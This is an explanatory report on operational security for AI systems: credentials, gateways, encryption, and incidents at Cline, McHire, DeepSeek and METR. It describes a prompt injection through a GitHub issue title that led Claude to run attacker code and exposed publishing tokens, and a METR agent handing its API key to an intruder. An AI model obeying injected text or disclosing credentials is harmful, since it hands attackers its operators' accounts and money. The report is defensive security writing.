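# Operational security for AI systems: keys, passwords and patches

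## What has to be kept secret and unaltered in an AI system

Operational security for AI systems is the everyday work of controlling who can read or change the computers, accounts and files on which an AI system runs. Most of this work is older than AI. A chatbot depends on web servers, databases, passwords and other people's software, much as a bank's website does, and an intruder who has the right password does not need to attack the model itself. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, that AI is software and so inherits many of the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain.

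AI adds some things worth stealing. The most valuable are usually the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Other targets are the training data, the prompts that steer the model, and users' conversations, which often contain things people would not put in an email.

### The path of one request

Suppose an employee of an insurance company asks the company's AI assistant to summarise a customer's claim. The employee logs in to an application, which fetches the claim from a database and builds a prompt from the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the text of the claim and the employee's question. In many companies, the application then sends this prompt to an AI gateway, a server that forwards requests to several AI providers and stores the keys for those providers.

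*Gateway Overview*, the documentation for any-llm-gateway, describes the next steps. The gateway checks the request's key and the budget, then forwards the prompt to the provider whose model the application named. The provider's model server runs the model and returns an answer. The gateway logs the length of the prompt and answer, the cost, the time, the user and the key, and passes the answer back to the application. Some companies also log the full text, which makes the log as sensitive as the database.

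The main security reason to use a gateway is to keep providers' API keys in one place. Without one, every application carries a copy of the provider's key, a string that lets a program use the paid service on the key owner's account. Redpanda's *How AI Gateway Works* describes an alternative in which applications call the gateway's address and the gateway supplies the provider's credentials. Each application then needs only a key that works at the gateway. In any-llm-gateway, an administrator can set an expiry date for such a "virtual" key or switch it off, while a single master key gives access to every function. Keeping fewer copies of the provider keys leaves fewer places from which they can leak, but the gateway holds all of them. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, warns that such central stores become a single point of failure.

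| Place | What an intruder could read or change | What gives access |
|---|---|---|
| User's account | That person's conversations and uploaded files | Password, or the token issued after login |
| Application | System prompt, program code, the tools the model may use | Developers' accounts, publishing tokens |
| AI gateway | Keys for every provider, spending limits | Master key, administrator's login |
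| Model server | Weights, prompts during processing | Administrator's login or storage credentials |
| Database | Customer records, stored conversations | Database password |
| Logs | Usage records, sometimes full prompts, sometimes keys that a program wrote there by mistake | Login or token for the logging service |
| Training storage | Training data, unfinished versions of the weights | Cloud storage credentials, researchers' accounts |

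The harm from a leaked key therefore depends on what it gives access to. A thief with the insurer's provider key can run the model at the insurer's expense but cannot copy its weights. If the thief has a credential for the provider's storage, they may be able to take the weights and run the model without paying the provider. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from a US research organisation, covers such assets from design to daily operation and lists access control among the safeguards for every phase.

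### Confidentiality and integrity

Security people sort these losses by the property that fails, such as confidentiality or integrity. NIST's glossary entry for *information security* defines confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure" and integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". Information is confidential if only authorised people and programs can read it. It has integrity if only authorised people and programs can change it, and if its owners can detect any unauthorised change.

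Confidentiality and integrity both failed at Cline, a company that makes an AI coding assistant. Developers install one edition of the assistant from npm, a public registry of software packages. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), an outsider obtained a token for publishing new versions there, which was a failure of confidentiality. On February 17, 2026, someone used the token to publish an altered version, which was a failure of integrity. The only changes were a new version number and an added command that installed a separate AI agent called OpenClaw on the developer's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays an account from the grith.ai blog, puts downloads of the altered version at about 4,000.

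The harm was small. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no sign that anyone took user data. But someone could just as easily have used the same token to publish something destructive.

### Credentials, permissions and patches

A password proves identity only while nobody else can guess or find it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require at least 15 characters when the password is the only proof, and at least eight when the login also requires a second proof, such as a code from a phone or a small hardware key. With this second requirement, called multi-factor authentication, a stolen password is not enough to open the account.

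Programs can't confirm a login with a phone, as people can. They identify themselves to one another with API keys and tokens, and the key or token is usually the only proof required, so any computer that presents it gets in. An API key typically works until someone cancels it. A token is a credential that a service issues after login, with set permissions and often an expiry date. According to GitGuardian, a long-lived token gives a thief more time to use it, while a short-lived one needs constant renewal and can lock a company out of its own services.

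A stolen credential's permissions determine what an intruder can do with it. The principle of least privilege gives each person or program only the access its task needs, so the insurer's assistant might be able to read claims but not delete them, and have no access to payroll. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends giving each application its own token with the minimum access to the model. Microsoft similarly advises letting each component use only its own stored secrets, so that an intruder who takes over one component does not get the rest.

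Digital signatures protect a file's integrity. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If even one byte of the file changes after signing, the check fails. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a service that signs on request, so the private key never leaves the service unencrypted. After the February incident, Cline began attaching a signed record to each npm release, linking it to the source code and the automated run that built it. But a signature proves only origin, so an attacker who slips altered files into the build before the signing step gets a valid signature on them.

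Other breaches need no credential because a flaw in the software lets an attacker in. A public catalogue identifies each known flaw by a CVE number, which consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. The software's maker publishes a patch, an update that removes the flaw. The patch protects only the machines that install it, and publishing it also helps attackers find the flaw. The exposure window is the time during which attackers can use a known flaw. For a leaked credential, it lasts until the credential stops working.

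### Deleting, rotating and revoking

It is easy to leave a key exposed after trying to remove it. Suppose one of the insurer's developers uploads code containing the provider key to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Deleting the line with the key still leaves it in the project's history. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* lists other places where it may survive, including other people's copies of the project and cached pages on GitHub. Rewriting the history can even help a thief, since anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new one and find what the owner removed.

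Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one. The application switches to the new key, but the old key still works for anyone who copied it. Only revocation, which makes the service reject the old key, stops them from using it. GitGuardian says that after a leak, "rotation does nothing, it's revocation that matters". People often blur the distinction. GitHub's own page recommends that owners "revoke and/or rotate" a leaked secret, which implies that either is enough, but GitHub's guide to security incidents correctly puts revocation first, as an immediate step, and replacement later. For several of its token types, GitHub lets anyone who has the text of a token revoke it.

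People may hesitate to revoke a key because doing so stops every program that depends on it. GitGuardian counts deactivated credentials among the common causes of outages. HMRC's *Handling secrets*, a standard from the UK tax authority, limits the disruption through separate secrets for each service and each environment (testing and live use, for example). Revoking one secret then interrupts only one service, which engineers can restore faster.

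On February 9, 2026, security researcher Adnan Khan publicly described a weakness that exposed Cline's publishing tokens. Cline began replacing them within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong npm token. Staff then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not display the exposed one. That token kept working for eight more days, until someone used it to publish the altered release. Cline now requires staff to test the old credential itself, the only check that would have caught the mistake.

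### Envelope encryption

Encryption makes a file unreadable without a key, but the key then has to be kept somewhere safe. Cloud companies mostly solve this problem with envelope encryption. For example, they would encrypt a file holding a month of the insurer's conversations with one key, then encrypt that key with another.

1. A program generates a random data key D and encrypts the file with it: C = Encrypt(D, F).
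2. A key service encrypts D with a wrapping key K, which never leaves the service: W = Encrypt(K, D).
3. The program stores C and W side by side, and erases F and the readable copy of D.
4. To read the file later, the program sends W to the key service. The service checks the program's permissions, decrypts W and returns D, and the program uses D to decrypt C.

Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes this procedure. In AWS's *Generate data keys*, the key service also generates D and returns one readable copy for immediate use and one encrypted copy for storage. Either way, a thief who copies the disk gets C and W but can read neither. Changing K also takes little work. For a thousand two-gigabyte files, the owner re-encrypts a thousand data keys, some tens of kilobytes in total, instead of two terabytes of conversations. AES-GCM, the cipher both companies use, also protects integrity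 by computing a tag that no longer matches if anyone alters the encrypted file.

Envelope encryption offers much less protection against an intruder who takes over a program that has permission to request decryption. The intruder can send the encrypted data key to the key service, as the program does every day, and receive the decrypted data key without stealing the master key. The file's secrecy then depends on the program's permissions and the credential it uses to identify itself. The owner can still log each use of the master key and cut off access, because every use has to pass through the key service.

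AWS points out that the key at the top of a chain of keys has to stay unencrypted, and it keeps its own inside tamper-resistant hardware. Smaller systems often have weaker protection. The gateway Majordomo encrypts the provider keys in its database, but reads the key that unlocks them from a settings file or an environment variable (a value that the operating system gives a program when it starts). An intruder who copies the database can decrypt the provider keys only if they can also read the gateway's settings. Companies can encrypt model weights by the same method, and add hardware that releases the key only to approved software.

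### Attacks on the model itself

Nearly everything so far would also apply to an online shop, but AI systems have further weaknesses in the model itself, which attackers can exploit without a stolen password or an unpatched server. For example, they can modify an input so that the model misjudges it. Such an input is called an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed limit signs.

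Prompt injection is the equivalent for language models. It exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in a document or web page that the model will read later. For example, a claimant could write to the insurer and include a sentence telling the assistant to recommend payment. The attack can work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands hidden in input such as a web form entry. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but language models offer no equally clean separation, so prompt injection cannot be patched the way a faulty web server can.

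The two sorts of weakness can combine, as they did at Cline. In December 2025 the company set up Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine that processed it, so instructions in a report's title could lead Claude to run an attacker's code. The remaining steps were conventional. The sorting job shared a cache of stored files with the nightly job that built Cline's releases, so an attacker could plant files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and collect the publishing tokens that the job held. Cline describes this as what an attacker could do, but according to the account that LWN relays, an attacker did obtain the npm token through an injected title.

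The attack began with prompt injection, but ordinary security practice would probably have stopped it at any later step. Cline could have prevented the sorting job from running commands or from sharing a cache with the release job. It could also have acted on Khan's private report of January 1, which went unaddressed for over five weeks. If the revocation on February 9 had worked, the altered release would not have appeared on February 17, no matter how easily strangers could manipulate Claude.

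That incident suggests that ordinary practice with keys, passwords and patches often determines whether attackers can steal an AI system's secrets or alter the system. One incident is weak evidence, but those of 2025 and 2026 make it possible to test the claim. Professional advice also supports it. RAND lists eight controls for AI products with outside users, and only one (a reporting route for harmful outputs, with rewards for finding ways around the model's restrictions) would look odd in a guide for an ordinary web service. But advice records what experts think matters, which may differ from how intruders actually get in. The claim would be wrong if attackers mostly got what they wanted through the model alone, or if they would have found another way in after the key was revoked or the patch installed.

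## Guessable and missing passwords: McHire and DeepSeek

McHire is the website that about 90% of McDonald's franchisees use to screen job applicants. Applicants chat with Olivia, a Paradox.ai bot that asks for their contact details and the shifts they can work, then gives them a personality test. In June 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, examined the site after seeing complaints on Reddit about Olivia's nonsensical answers. Within a few hours, they had access to every chat on the system.

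### How the researchers got in

ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?* describes how the researchers first applied for a job and attempted prompt injection on the chatbot, Olivia, which seemed to be limited to prepared responses. They then tried the login page for restaurant owners. The page directed McDonald's staff to single sign-on, in which one central login opens many services, but it also had a smaller link for "Paradox team members". There they entered "123456" as both username and password and were logged in.

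The login only made the researchers administrators of a test restaurant whose employees were all Paradox.ai staff. To see how the system worked, they applied for a job at the test restaurant and then opened their application from the restaurant's side. Their browser requested the application by a serial number, about 64.2 million. When they tried lower numbers, the server returned the records of real McDonald's applicants. Each record included the applicant's name, email address, phone number and everything they had entered in the forms, as well as a token for logging in as that applicant, which gave access to the raw chat.

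Carroll and Curry reported the problem at 5:46 pm Eastern time on June 30. Paradox.ai had published no contact for security reports, so they emailed whoever they could find. The password stopped working within an hour and 45 minutes. Paradox.ai confirmed the next evening, about 28 hours after the report, that it had resolved both issues. The company's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says the fix took only a few hours.

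The two sides count the exposed records differently. Carroll and Curry refer to more than 64 million applicants. That figure matches the serial number, so it is better read as the maximum number of records than as a count of people, some of whom may have applied more than once. Paradox says most of the records were chats with no candidate attached and no personal information, but gives no total. It says the researchers downloaded only seven records, five of which contained personal information, and that the flaw exposed no Social Security numbers.

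Paradox is also confident that nobody else had used the test account, which had been idle since 2019. That may well be true, but according to ian.sh, the serial-number trick worked from any McHire account with access to an inbox. A dishonest restaurant manager could have used it without the test account, and Paradox does not say whether it checked for that.

### Login and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person may read or change. McHire failed at both, and the two faults needed different fixes.

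A strong password, or a second proof of identity, would have kept Carroll and Curry out of the test account, but it would not have stopped the manager with a legitimate login. That requires the server to check on every request that the record belongs to a restaurant the account is allowed to see. With that check in place, "123456" would have opened only a test restaurant with no real applicants. The missing check did more of the damage than the weak password. Programmers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, the "IDOR" in the researchers' title. Long random record numbers would make it harder to exploit, but they are a poor substitute for the check.

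Meta's AI chatbot had a similar fault, though it didn't involve a weak password. *Meta fixes bug that could leak users’ AI prompts and generated content* (Dissent, 2025) relays a TechCrunch report that users of the chatbot could see other people's private prompts and the responses. Sandeep Hodkasia, who runs a security testing firm, found the flaw while studying how logged-in users edit their prompts. He reported it on December 26, 2024, and Meta fixed it on January 24, 2025. Meta found no sign of malicious use and paid him $10,000.

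### DeepSeek's open database

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, left a database on the internet that required no username or password. In January 2025, while its R1 model was attracting worldwide attention, the cloud-security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's publicly accessible systems and found the database within minutes. Most of the roughly 30 web addresses Wiz found were harmless, such as the chatbot and a status page, but two also led to the database, where anyone could type commands from a browser.

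One table held over a million log entries, dating from January 6 onwards. They contained chat histories, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services, all in plain text. Visitors had full control of the database, so they could have changed or deleted entries as well as read them. Depending on the settings, they might also have been able to read passwords and files elsewhere on the server. Wiz did not try this, and says it ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what was there. It does not say how many entries its staff read or how many users were affected. A single conversation can produce many log entries, so there could be far fewer than a million users.

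Wiz had trouble finding a contact at DeepSeek, so it wrote to every company email address and LinkedIn profile it could find, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*. It received no reply, but the database was closed within half an hour. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, said the closure took "less than an hour" in a Reuters story carried by Deccan Herald. He added that the database was so easy to find that others had probably found it too, which is reasonable but unproven.

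Closing the database did not revoke the leaked API keys, and Wiz does not say whether DeepSeek did that too.

A password would have stopped a casual visitor. A better first defence is a firewall rule that lets only the company's own servers connect, since outsiders have no need to connect to a log database. The rule would have kept them out even if someone forgot to set the password. DeepSeek could also have limited the harm by removing keys from the logs before storing them. Leaving servers open without a login is a common mistake, and operators of Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many computers, have also made it.

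### What NIST requires of a password

NIST wrote its 2025 password rules for US government systems, and other organisations can adopt them voluntarily. McHire's test password, "123456", would have failed them. It had six characters, and the rules require at least 15 when a password is the only proof of identity. The rules also require services to check each new password against a blocklist of common, expected or previously leaked ones. "123456" belongs on any such list, and NIST suggests blocking the username too, which was also "123456".

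NIST forbids password rules that require a capital letter, a digit and a symbol. People follow these rules in predictable ways, such as turning "password" into "Password1!", and attackers know this. Making a password longer helps more. If a machine picks each character at random from the 94 printable characters on a standard keyboard, a password of *n* characters has 94ⁿ possible values. Its strength in bits is *n* × log₂ 94, or about 6.55*n*, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Fifteen characters give about 98 bits.

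The table assumes an attacker who has stolen a service's file of scrambled passwords and can test ten billion guesses a second. That rate is consistent with NIST's remark that attackers can test "many billions".

| Randomly chosen password | Possible values | Bits | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 digits | 1 million | 20 | 0.0001 seconds |
| 7 digits | 10 million | 23 | 0.001 seconds |
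| 8 characters | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 52 | 7 days |
| 15 characters | 4 × 10²⁹ | 98 | Over a trillion years |

An attacker at a login page gets far fewer guesses, because NIST requires services to disable a password after at most 100 failures in a row. With 100 guesses, the attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a random six-digit password. But "123456" is among the first passwords anyone would guess, so a limit on failures would not have protected it.

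The 98-bit figure is just as misleading for a password that a person made up. "mchirepassword1" also has 15 characters, but an attacker who knew the site might guess it quickly. For such passwords, NIST relies on length and the blocklist rather than trying to estimate bits. It also requires services to allow password managers, which can generate and remember random passwords.

A long password does not help once someone steals it. The news site Krebs on Security (2025) reported that malware on a Paradox.ai developer's device had stolen hundreds of passwords at the end of June 2025, the same week that Carroll and Curry got into McHire. Many were weak variations on one another. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox accounts of several large clients, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked,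 and that since 2020 it had required single sign-on with multi-factor authentication.

Multi-factor authentication is the usual answer to stolen passwords, and NIST requires it wherever federal agencies make personal information available online. It would have stopped the McHire login, but the old test account accepted a password alone. Even with multi-factor authentication, a thief may be able to skip both the password and the second proof by stealing a cookie, a token that the browser keeps after a login so that the user does not have to log in again for every page. The malware took the developer's single sign-on cookie, which had an expiry date in December 2025. A service can reject a cookie before it expires, so the date does not prove that this one still worked. But six months is far longer than the 24 hours that NIST recommends as the maximum between logins for accounts that use two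 proofs.

### Why keys should change on a schedule and passwords should not

The developer's single sign-on password ended in "202506", which Krebs on Security suggests may stand for June 2025. If so, the developer may have been updating the date at the end of an old password. People often make small changes like this when a service makes them change their password every few months. *NIST Special Publication 800-63*, an FAQ about an earlier edition of NIST's rules, calls the result "a false sense of security", because attackers who have an old password can try the same changes. People also choose weaker passwords when they know they will have to change them soon. NIST therefore forbids scheduled changes, but requires a change when there is evidence that someone has obtained the password.

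Neither problem applies to a key that a program generates, because the new key is random and unrelated to the old one, and nobody has to remember it. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* recommends replacing keys periodically and deleting the old ones. University of Illinois Technology Services' *Secret Management Resources for Software Developers* (2026) recommends using automation to do so at least every 90 days.

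Replacing keys on a schedule has a modest benefit. If a thief copies a key at a random moment in a 90-day cycle, the key will work for another 45 days on average, provided that the owner revokes each old key on schedule. That is long enough to run up a bill or copy a database. Scheduled replacement mainly helps with thefts that nobody notices. NIST's draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), which covers encryption keys, warns that when people distribute keys by hand, changing them more often creates more chances to expose one.

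Paradox tightened its password standards after creating the McHire test account, but nobody updated that account's password. Services normally check a password against the blocklist when someone sets it, so an old password can stay in use for years after the rules change. A scheduled password change would have brought the account under the new standards. But closing unused accounts would have solved the problem without making every employee invent new passwords, and Paradox says the account should have been decommissioned.

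### What was specific to AI

Almost nothing about how these faults worked was specific to AI. A job site with an ordinary web form could have exposed its applicants' data in the same way, and companies were leaving databases open long before chatbots.

AI made more of a difference to what data was exposed, at least at DeepSeek. People tell a chatbot things they wouldn't enter in a web form, such as a medical worry or a draft of a difficult letter to their employer, and a service that logs whole prompts collects all of this in one place. However, neither Wiz nor Carroll and Curry measured how sensitive the exposed chats were, and most of what Olivia collected was standard job application information.

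Wiz also says that companies often overlook security because they are adopting AI so quickly. Wiz sells cloud security and offers no comparison with other industries. DeepSeek fits the explanation fairly well, since it was growing quickly and one of the two exposed addresses began with "dev", a common label for systems that developers use for testing. The explanation doesn't fit McHire, whose test account had existed since 2019. Paradox had announced that February that it had passed two well-known security audits. According to Krebs on Security, Paradox said its contractors did not have to meet its internal standards at the time.

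Both companies could have found their mistakes with routine checks. Paradox could have listed its accounts with their last login dates, and DeepSeek could have scanned its own addresses from outside, as Wiz did.

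## A stolen API key at METR and the resale of AI access

The people who found the faults at McHire and DeepSeek reported them, but in March 2026 an attacker stole an API key from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and used it to run models for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000, according to the account METR (2026) published in August. METR did not have to pay because the models' developer had given it free credits.

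### How an agent gave away its key

A METR researcher was running AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately put the server on the public internet, behind a Google login. But the application was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote most of it, and its login check "failed open". A fault silently switched the check off instead of locking everyone out, and the server stayed open for several days.

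METR suspects that the attacker found the server through certificate transparency lists. A website needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections, and these public lists record new certificates and the names of their sites. Anyone can search the lists for new sites whose names suggest that they run AI agents. The servers for those sites may well hold provider keys.

The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent handed it over. The attacker also added an SSH key to the server, a login credential that would have kept working after the researcher repaired the login page.

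A more cautious model might have refused the request, but that would have been weak protection. The attacker could change files on the server, so they could probably have found the key there without the agent's help. Some newer designs keep keys out of agents' reach so that agents cannot reveal them.

### Why METR did not notice for three weeks

METR's large evaluations use huge amounts of text, so heavy usage looked normal. Its staff were also used to odd error messages about exceeding usage limits, many of them spurious, especially when testing models before release. METR's internal dashboard did not show all users which requests the provider had rejected for exceeding those limits. Because the credits were free, there was no bill to alarm anyone and no money to run out. METR could not set a spending limit on this type of key at the time.

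Heavy legitimate use can hide a theft. The METR thief used $600,000 of access over 21 days, an average of about $28,600 a day. Suppose a research group normally spends between $100,000 and $200,000 a day. If a thief adds $28,600 to a $150,000 day, the total is still well within the normal range. But if each project has its own key, and the stolen key normally costs $200 a day, the theft raises that key's spending more than a hundredfold.

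In February 2026, a thief used a Google key belonging to a small software company in Mexico to run up an AI bill of about $82,000 in two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). That is about $41,000 a day, not far above the METR thief's average. The company normally spent about $180 a month on AI, so the surge was easy to see, but it noticed only after most of the charges had built up. Google says customers are responsible for protecting their own keys, and it had not reduced the bill when the story appeared.

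Once METR realised that the extra usage did not come from an evaluation, it traced the usage to the researcher's server. It shut the server down, cut off the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the server and wiped the researcher's laptop. It has since tightened its rules on putting METR credentials on personal machines, and researchers now need a security review before they put an application on the public internet. METR also reduced false alarms and added spending alerts to keys where the provider allows them.

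### What the stolen key could not open

The theft could have been much worse, because METR also has access to unreleased models and to versions without the usual safeguards. The researcher's key could not be used for either, because METR sorts its data and credentials into four classes and restricts access to the two most sensitive.

| Class | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts that METR has made public | None |
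| Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models | Keys for public models |
| Sensitive model access | Outputs from private models, and models' hidden reasoning | Keys for unreleased models, hidden reasoning, or models without safeguards |
| Highly sensitive information | Developers' training methods, release dates, internal incidents | None listed |

The researcher had no access to the last two classes, so the server held nothing from them. This restriction, an example of least privilege, limited the harm more than anything METR did after the theft.

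The separation worked less well in May, when attackers began a sustained campaign against METR. A tip-off suggested that they wanted money and perhaps access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried passwords leaked from other sites and sent staff phishing messages. Meanwhile, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public transcript viewer. The database should have held nothing more sensitive than outputs from public models, but someone had mistakenly put sensitive model data in it. An independent researcher found the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had probed the same address in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or read any non-public data.

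METR turned off nearly all its public services after the tip-off. It brought the faulty service back a few days later without noticing the flaw, but the attackers happened not to return to it. METR now runs its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems, so a mistake in one should no longer expose the other.

### How thieves test and resell keys

The cloud-security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for this kind of theft, from LLM, the abbreviation for large language model. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described an early case. The intruders entered a system through a flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. The flaw had been assigned a CVE number in 2021. They found credentials for a cloud account on the system, and they had a script that could check whether stolen credentials worked at ten AI services.

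The script tested the credential for free by sending a request with an invalid setting. The type of error returned showed whether the credential had access to the model. The script also checked whether the owner was recording prompts. Both steps leave traces in the cloud provider's logs, and Sysdig published a rule for detecting the invalid requests. An owner who watches for these traces may catch a thief before the thief runs up a large bill.

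The thief can resell access through a reverse proxy, a server that passes customers' requests to the stolen accounts. It works much like a company's AI gateway. Customers never see the stolen keys, and the seller can replace a key when its owner revokes it.

Sysdig calculated that such a theft could, at worst, cost the victim over $46,000 a day for the use of Claude 2. Amazon limited use to 500,000 tokens (fragments of text) a minute in each region, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand. That comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day, and the thief could use four regions, for a total of $46,080. The estimate applies if the account's owner has not set a spending cap, so that only Amazon's rate limit restricts spending.

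Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows what some buyers do with resold access. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys for Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models, to produce illicit content. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members built tools to get around the models' safeguards, others adapted and sold the tools, and users generated images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. These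 are Microsoft's allegations, although the group's members reacted to the lawsuit by publicly blaming one another.

By 2026 the trade had grown more commercial. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes "LLM mixers", services that pool stolen keys and sell access to them. One offered an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. In one incident, an attacker used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 requests for that service in under eight hours. The service also has outages, which Google attributes to victims revoking their keys. David's *LLMjacking* (2026) reports that some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day, and some lost $1 million before they cut off the access. Google learned of many such cases because victims called in its investigators, so these cases are probably worse than average.

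Other criminals use the keys to attack third parties. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, describes a hacking tool that the security company Bitsight found for sale on a restricted forum. The buyer pastes in stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a budget and gives the tool a list of targets. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which Bitsight could not verify. The key's owner pays for the attack. Stolen access also makes the attack harder to trace to whoever launched it, as Kirk (2026) points out in *Inside the underground market for AI access*.

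Criminals do not always need a stolen key. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators running offensive tools on AI servers that it had left open as bait. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) recorded 35,000 attack sessions against similar decoys and linked some of the activity to a marketplace that sold AI access at 40–60% below the normal price. Requiring a login on AI servers, as DeepSeek should have done with its database, would stop most of this abuse.

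Sellers can offer cheap access without using stolen keys. Kirk found some who open large numbers of fake accounts to collect free trial credits. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chatbots and other AI products into an API, and 93% of them dated from 2026. Most AI companies' terms forbid this, but it can be done without anyone else's key. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) explains that part of the demand for resold access comes from countries where the leading companies do not sell it. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of the cheap access on sale comes from stolen keys.

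### How many AI keys leak, and how many still work

Many keys leak because developers leave them in code they publish. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 1,275,105 secrets for AI services in code published on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. About 113,000 of them were DeepSeek keys. Some of the increase may come from better detection, since GitGuardian added many detectors for AI services that year. The total also includes secrets for search tools and other services that developers use alongside models.

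GitGuardian does not say how many of those AI secrets still worked. It did retest leaked secrets of all kinds that had been valid in 2022, and over 64% of them still worked in January 2026. The share may be lower for AI keys, because a stolen one can run up a large bill, which gives its owner more reason to revoke it.

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites and found 1,037 apparent OpenAI keys, of which 181 still worked. Most of the others were probably real keys that their owners had already revoked. After the researchers warned the sites, the number of visible OpenAI keys fell by 71% within two weeks. But many owners removed a key from the page without revoking it. Across all 14 services in the study, the number of visible credentials fell by half, while the number that still worked fell by only 26%.

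For years Google told developers that they could safely put keys for services such as Google Maps in public web pages, because the keys only identified the project to bill. But when a developer later switched on Gemini, Google's AI model, in the same project, the old key also gave access to Gemini, without any warning from Google. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, found 2,863 working keys of this kind on public web pages, including some of Google's own. The keys' owners had followed Google's instructions, so it would be unfair to blame them for carelessness. Google at first said this behaviour was intended, then began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini.

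Keys also leak from infected computers. Okta, which sells login services, found 24 working API keys for four AI services in data that malware had stolen from 5,871 machines. Criminals had given the data away to attract customers. Intruders can get many more keys at once from an AI gateway such as LiteLLM, and Microsoft (2026) has seen attackers target AI infrastructure for the provider keys it holds.

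### Limiting what a stolen key can do

A spending cap would have reduced METR's loss the most. With a cap of $1,000 a day, the thief could have used at most $21,000 in 21 days instead of $600,000. At the thief's average rate, the key would have stopped working after about 50 minutes each day. The researcher's own agents would have stopped too, which would probably have exposed the theft within a day or two.

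But the cap has to be higher than the owner's spending on a busy day. A $1,000 cap might suit one researcher's side project but stop a large evaluation within minutes. This is another reason to give each project its own key, since each cap can then be close to what the project needs. An alert is useful where a cap would be too disruptive, as long as someone can read it and revoke the key, even at night or on a weekend.

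A spending cap also doesn't protect confidentiality. The Google keys that Leon found could open files that the owner had uploaded to Gemini, and copying those files would cost a thief too little to reach the cap. A thief could also still spend $1,000 a day on attacks against other people, or use up the allowance every morning and keep the owner's service offline for the rest of the day.

Owners can reduce these risks by limiting what each key can access. If a key works only with Google Maps, a thief who copies it from a web page cannot use it to read Gemini files. Google says new keys from AI Studio, its site for Gemini developers, will work only with Gemini by default. A key limited to a small, cheap model is worth less to a reseller than one that works with every model the provider sells.

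A key can also be limited to certain network addresses, such as those of the company's own servers, so that a thief who finds it in public code can't use it from elsewhere. This would have helped less at METR, where the attacker had a login to the server and could have sent requests from there. But the attacker would then have needed the server as well as the key, so shutting down the server would have ended the theft.

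Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. Okta's stolen data included 561 login tokens for Anthropic's services, and 397 of them had expired by the time the criminals released the data. Only 6% of the 9,829 Google tokens had expired. Okta recommends that programs use access tokens that last minutes or hours instead of permanent API keys. A program then needs a longer-lived refresh token to obtain new access tokens, and malware can steal that too. Okta therefore advises keeping the refresh token in the operating system's protected password store rather than in a plain settings file, where malware could find it or an AI agent could read and disclose it.

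## A leaked key that was never revoked: LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free AI gateway that companies run on their own servers so that their programs can call more than 100 AI models in a single format. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) calls it the most popular open-source gateway for language models. Twice in 2026, attackers used its official download channels to distribute versions that stole credentials. The second attack, in October, began with a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in a file in May. Staff soon noticed and removed the file, but they never revoked the key.

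LiteLLM keeps all of a company's AI provider keys in one database, so an intruder who breaks into that company's gateway gets all of them. An intruder who alters LiteLLM itself can collect the keys of every company that installs the altered version. Encrypting the database does little to prevent this, because malicious code inside LiteLLM can usually decrypt the keys just as LiteLLM does.

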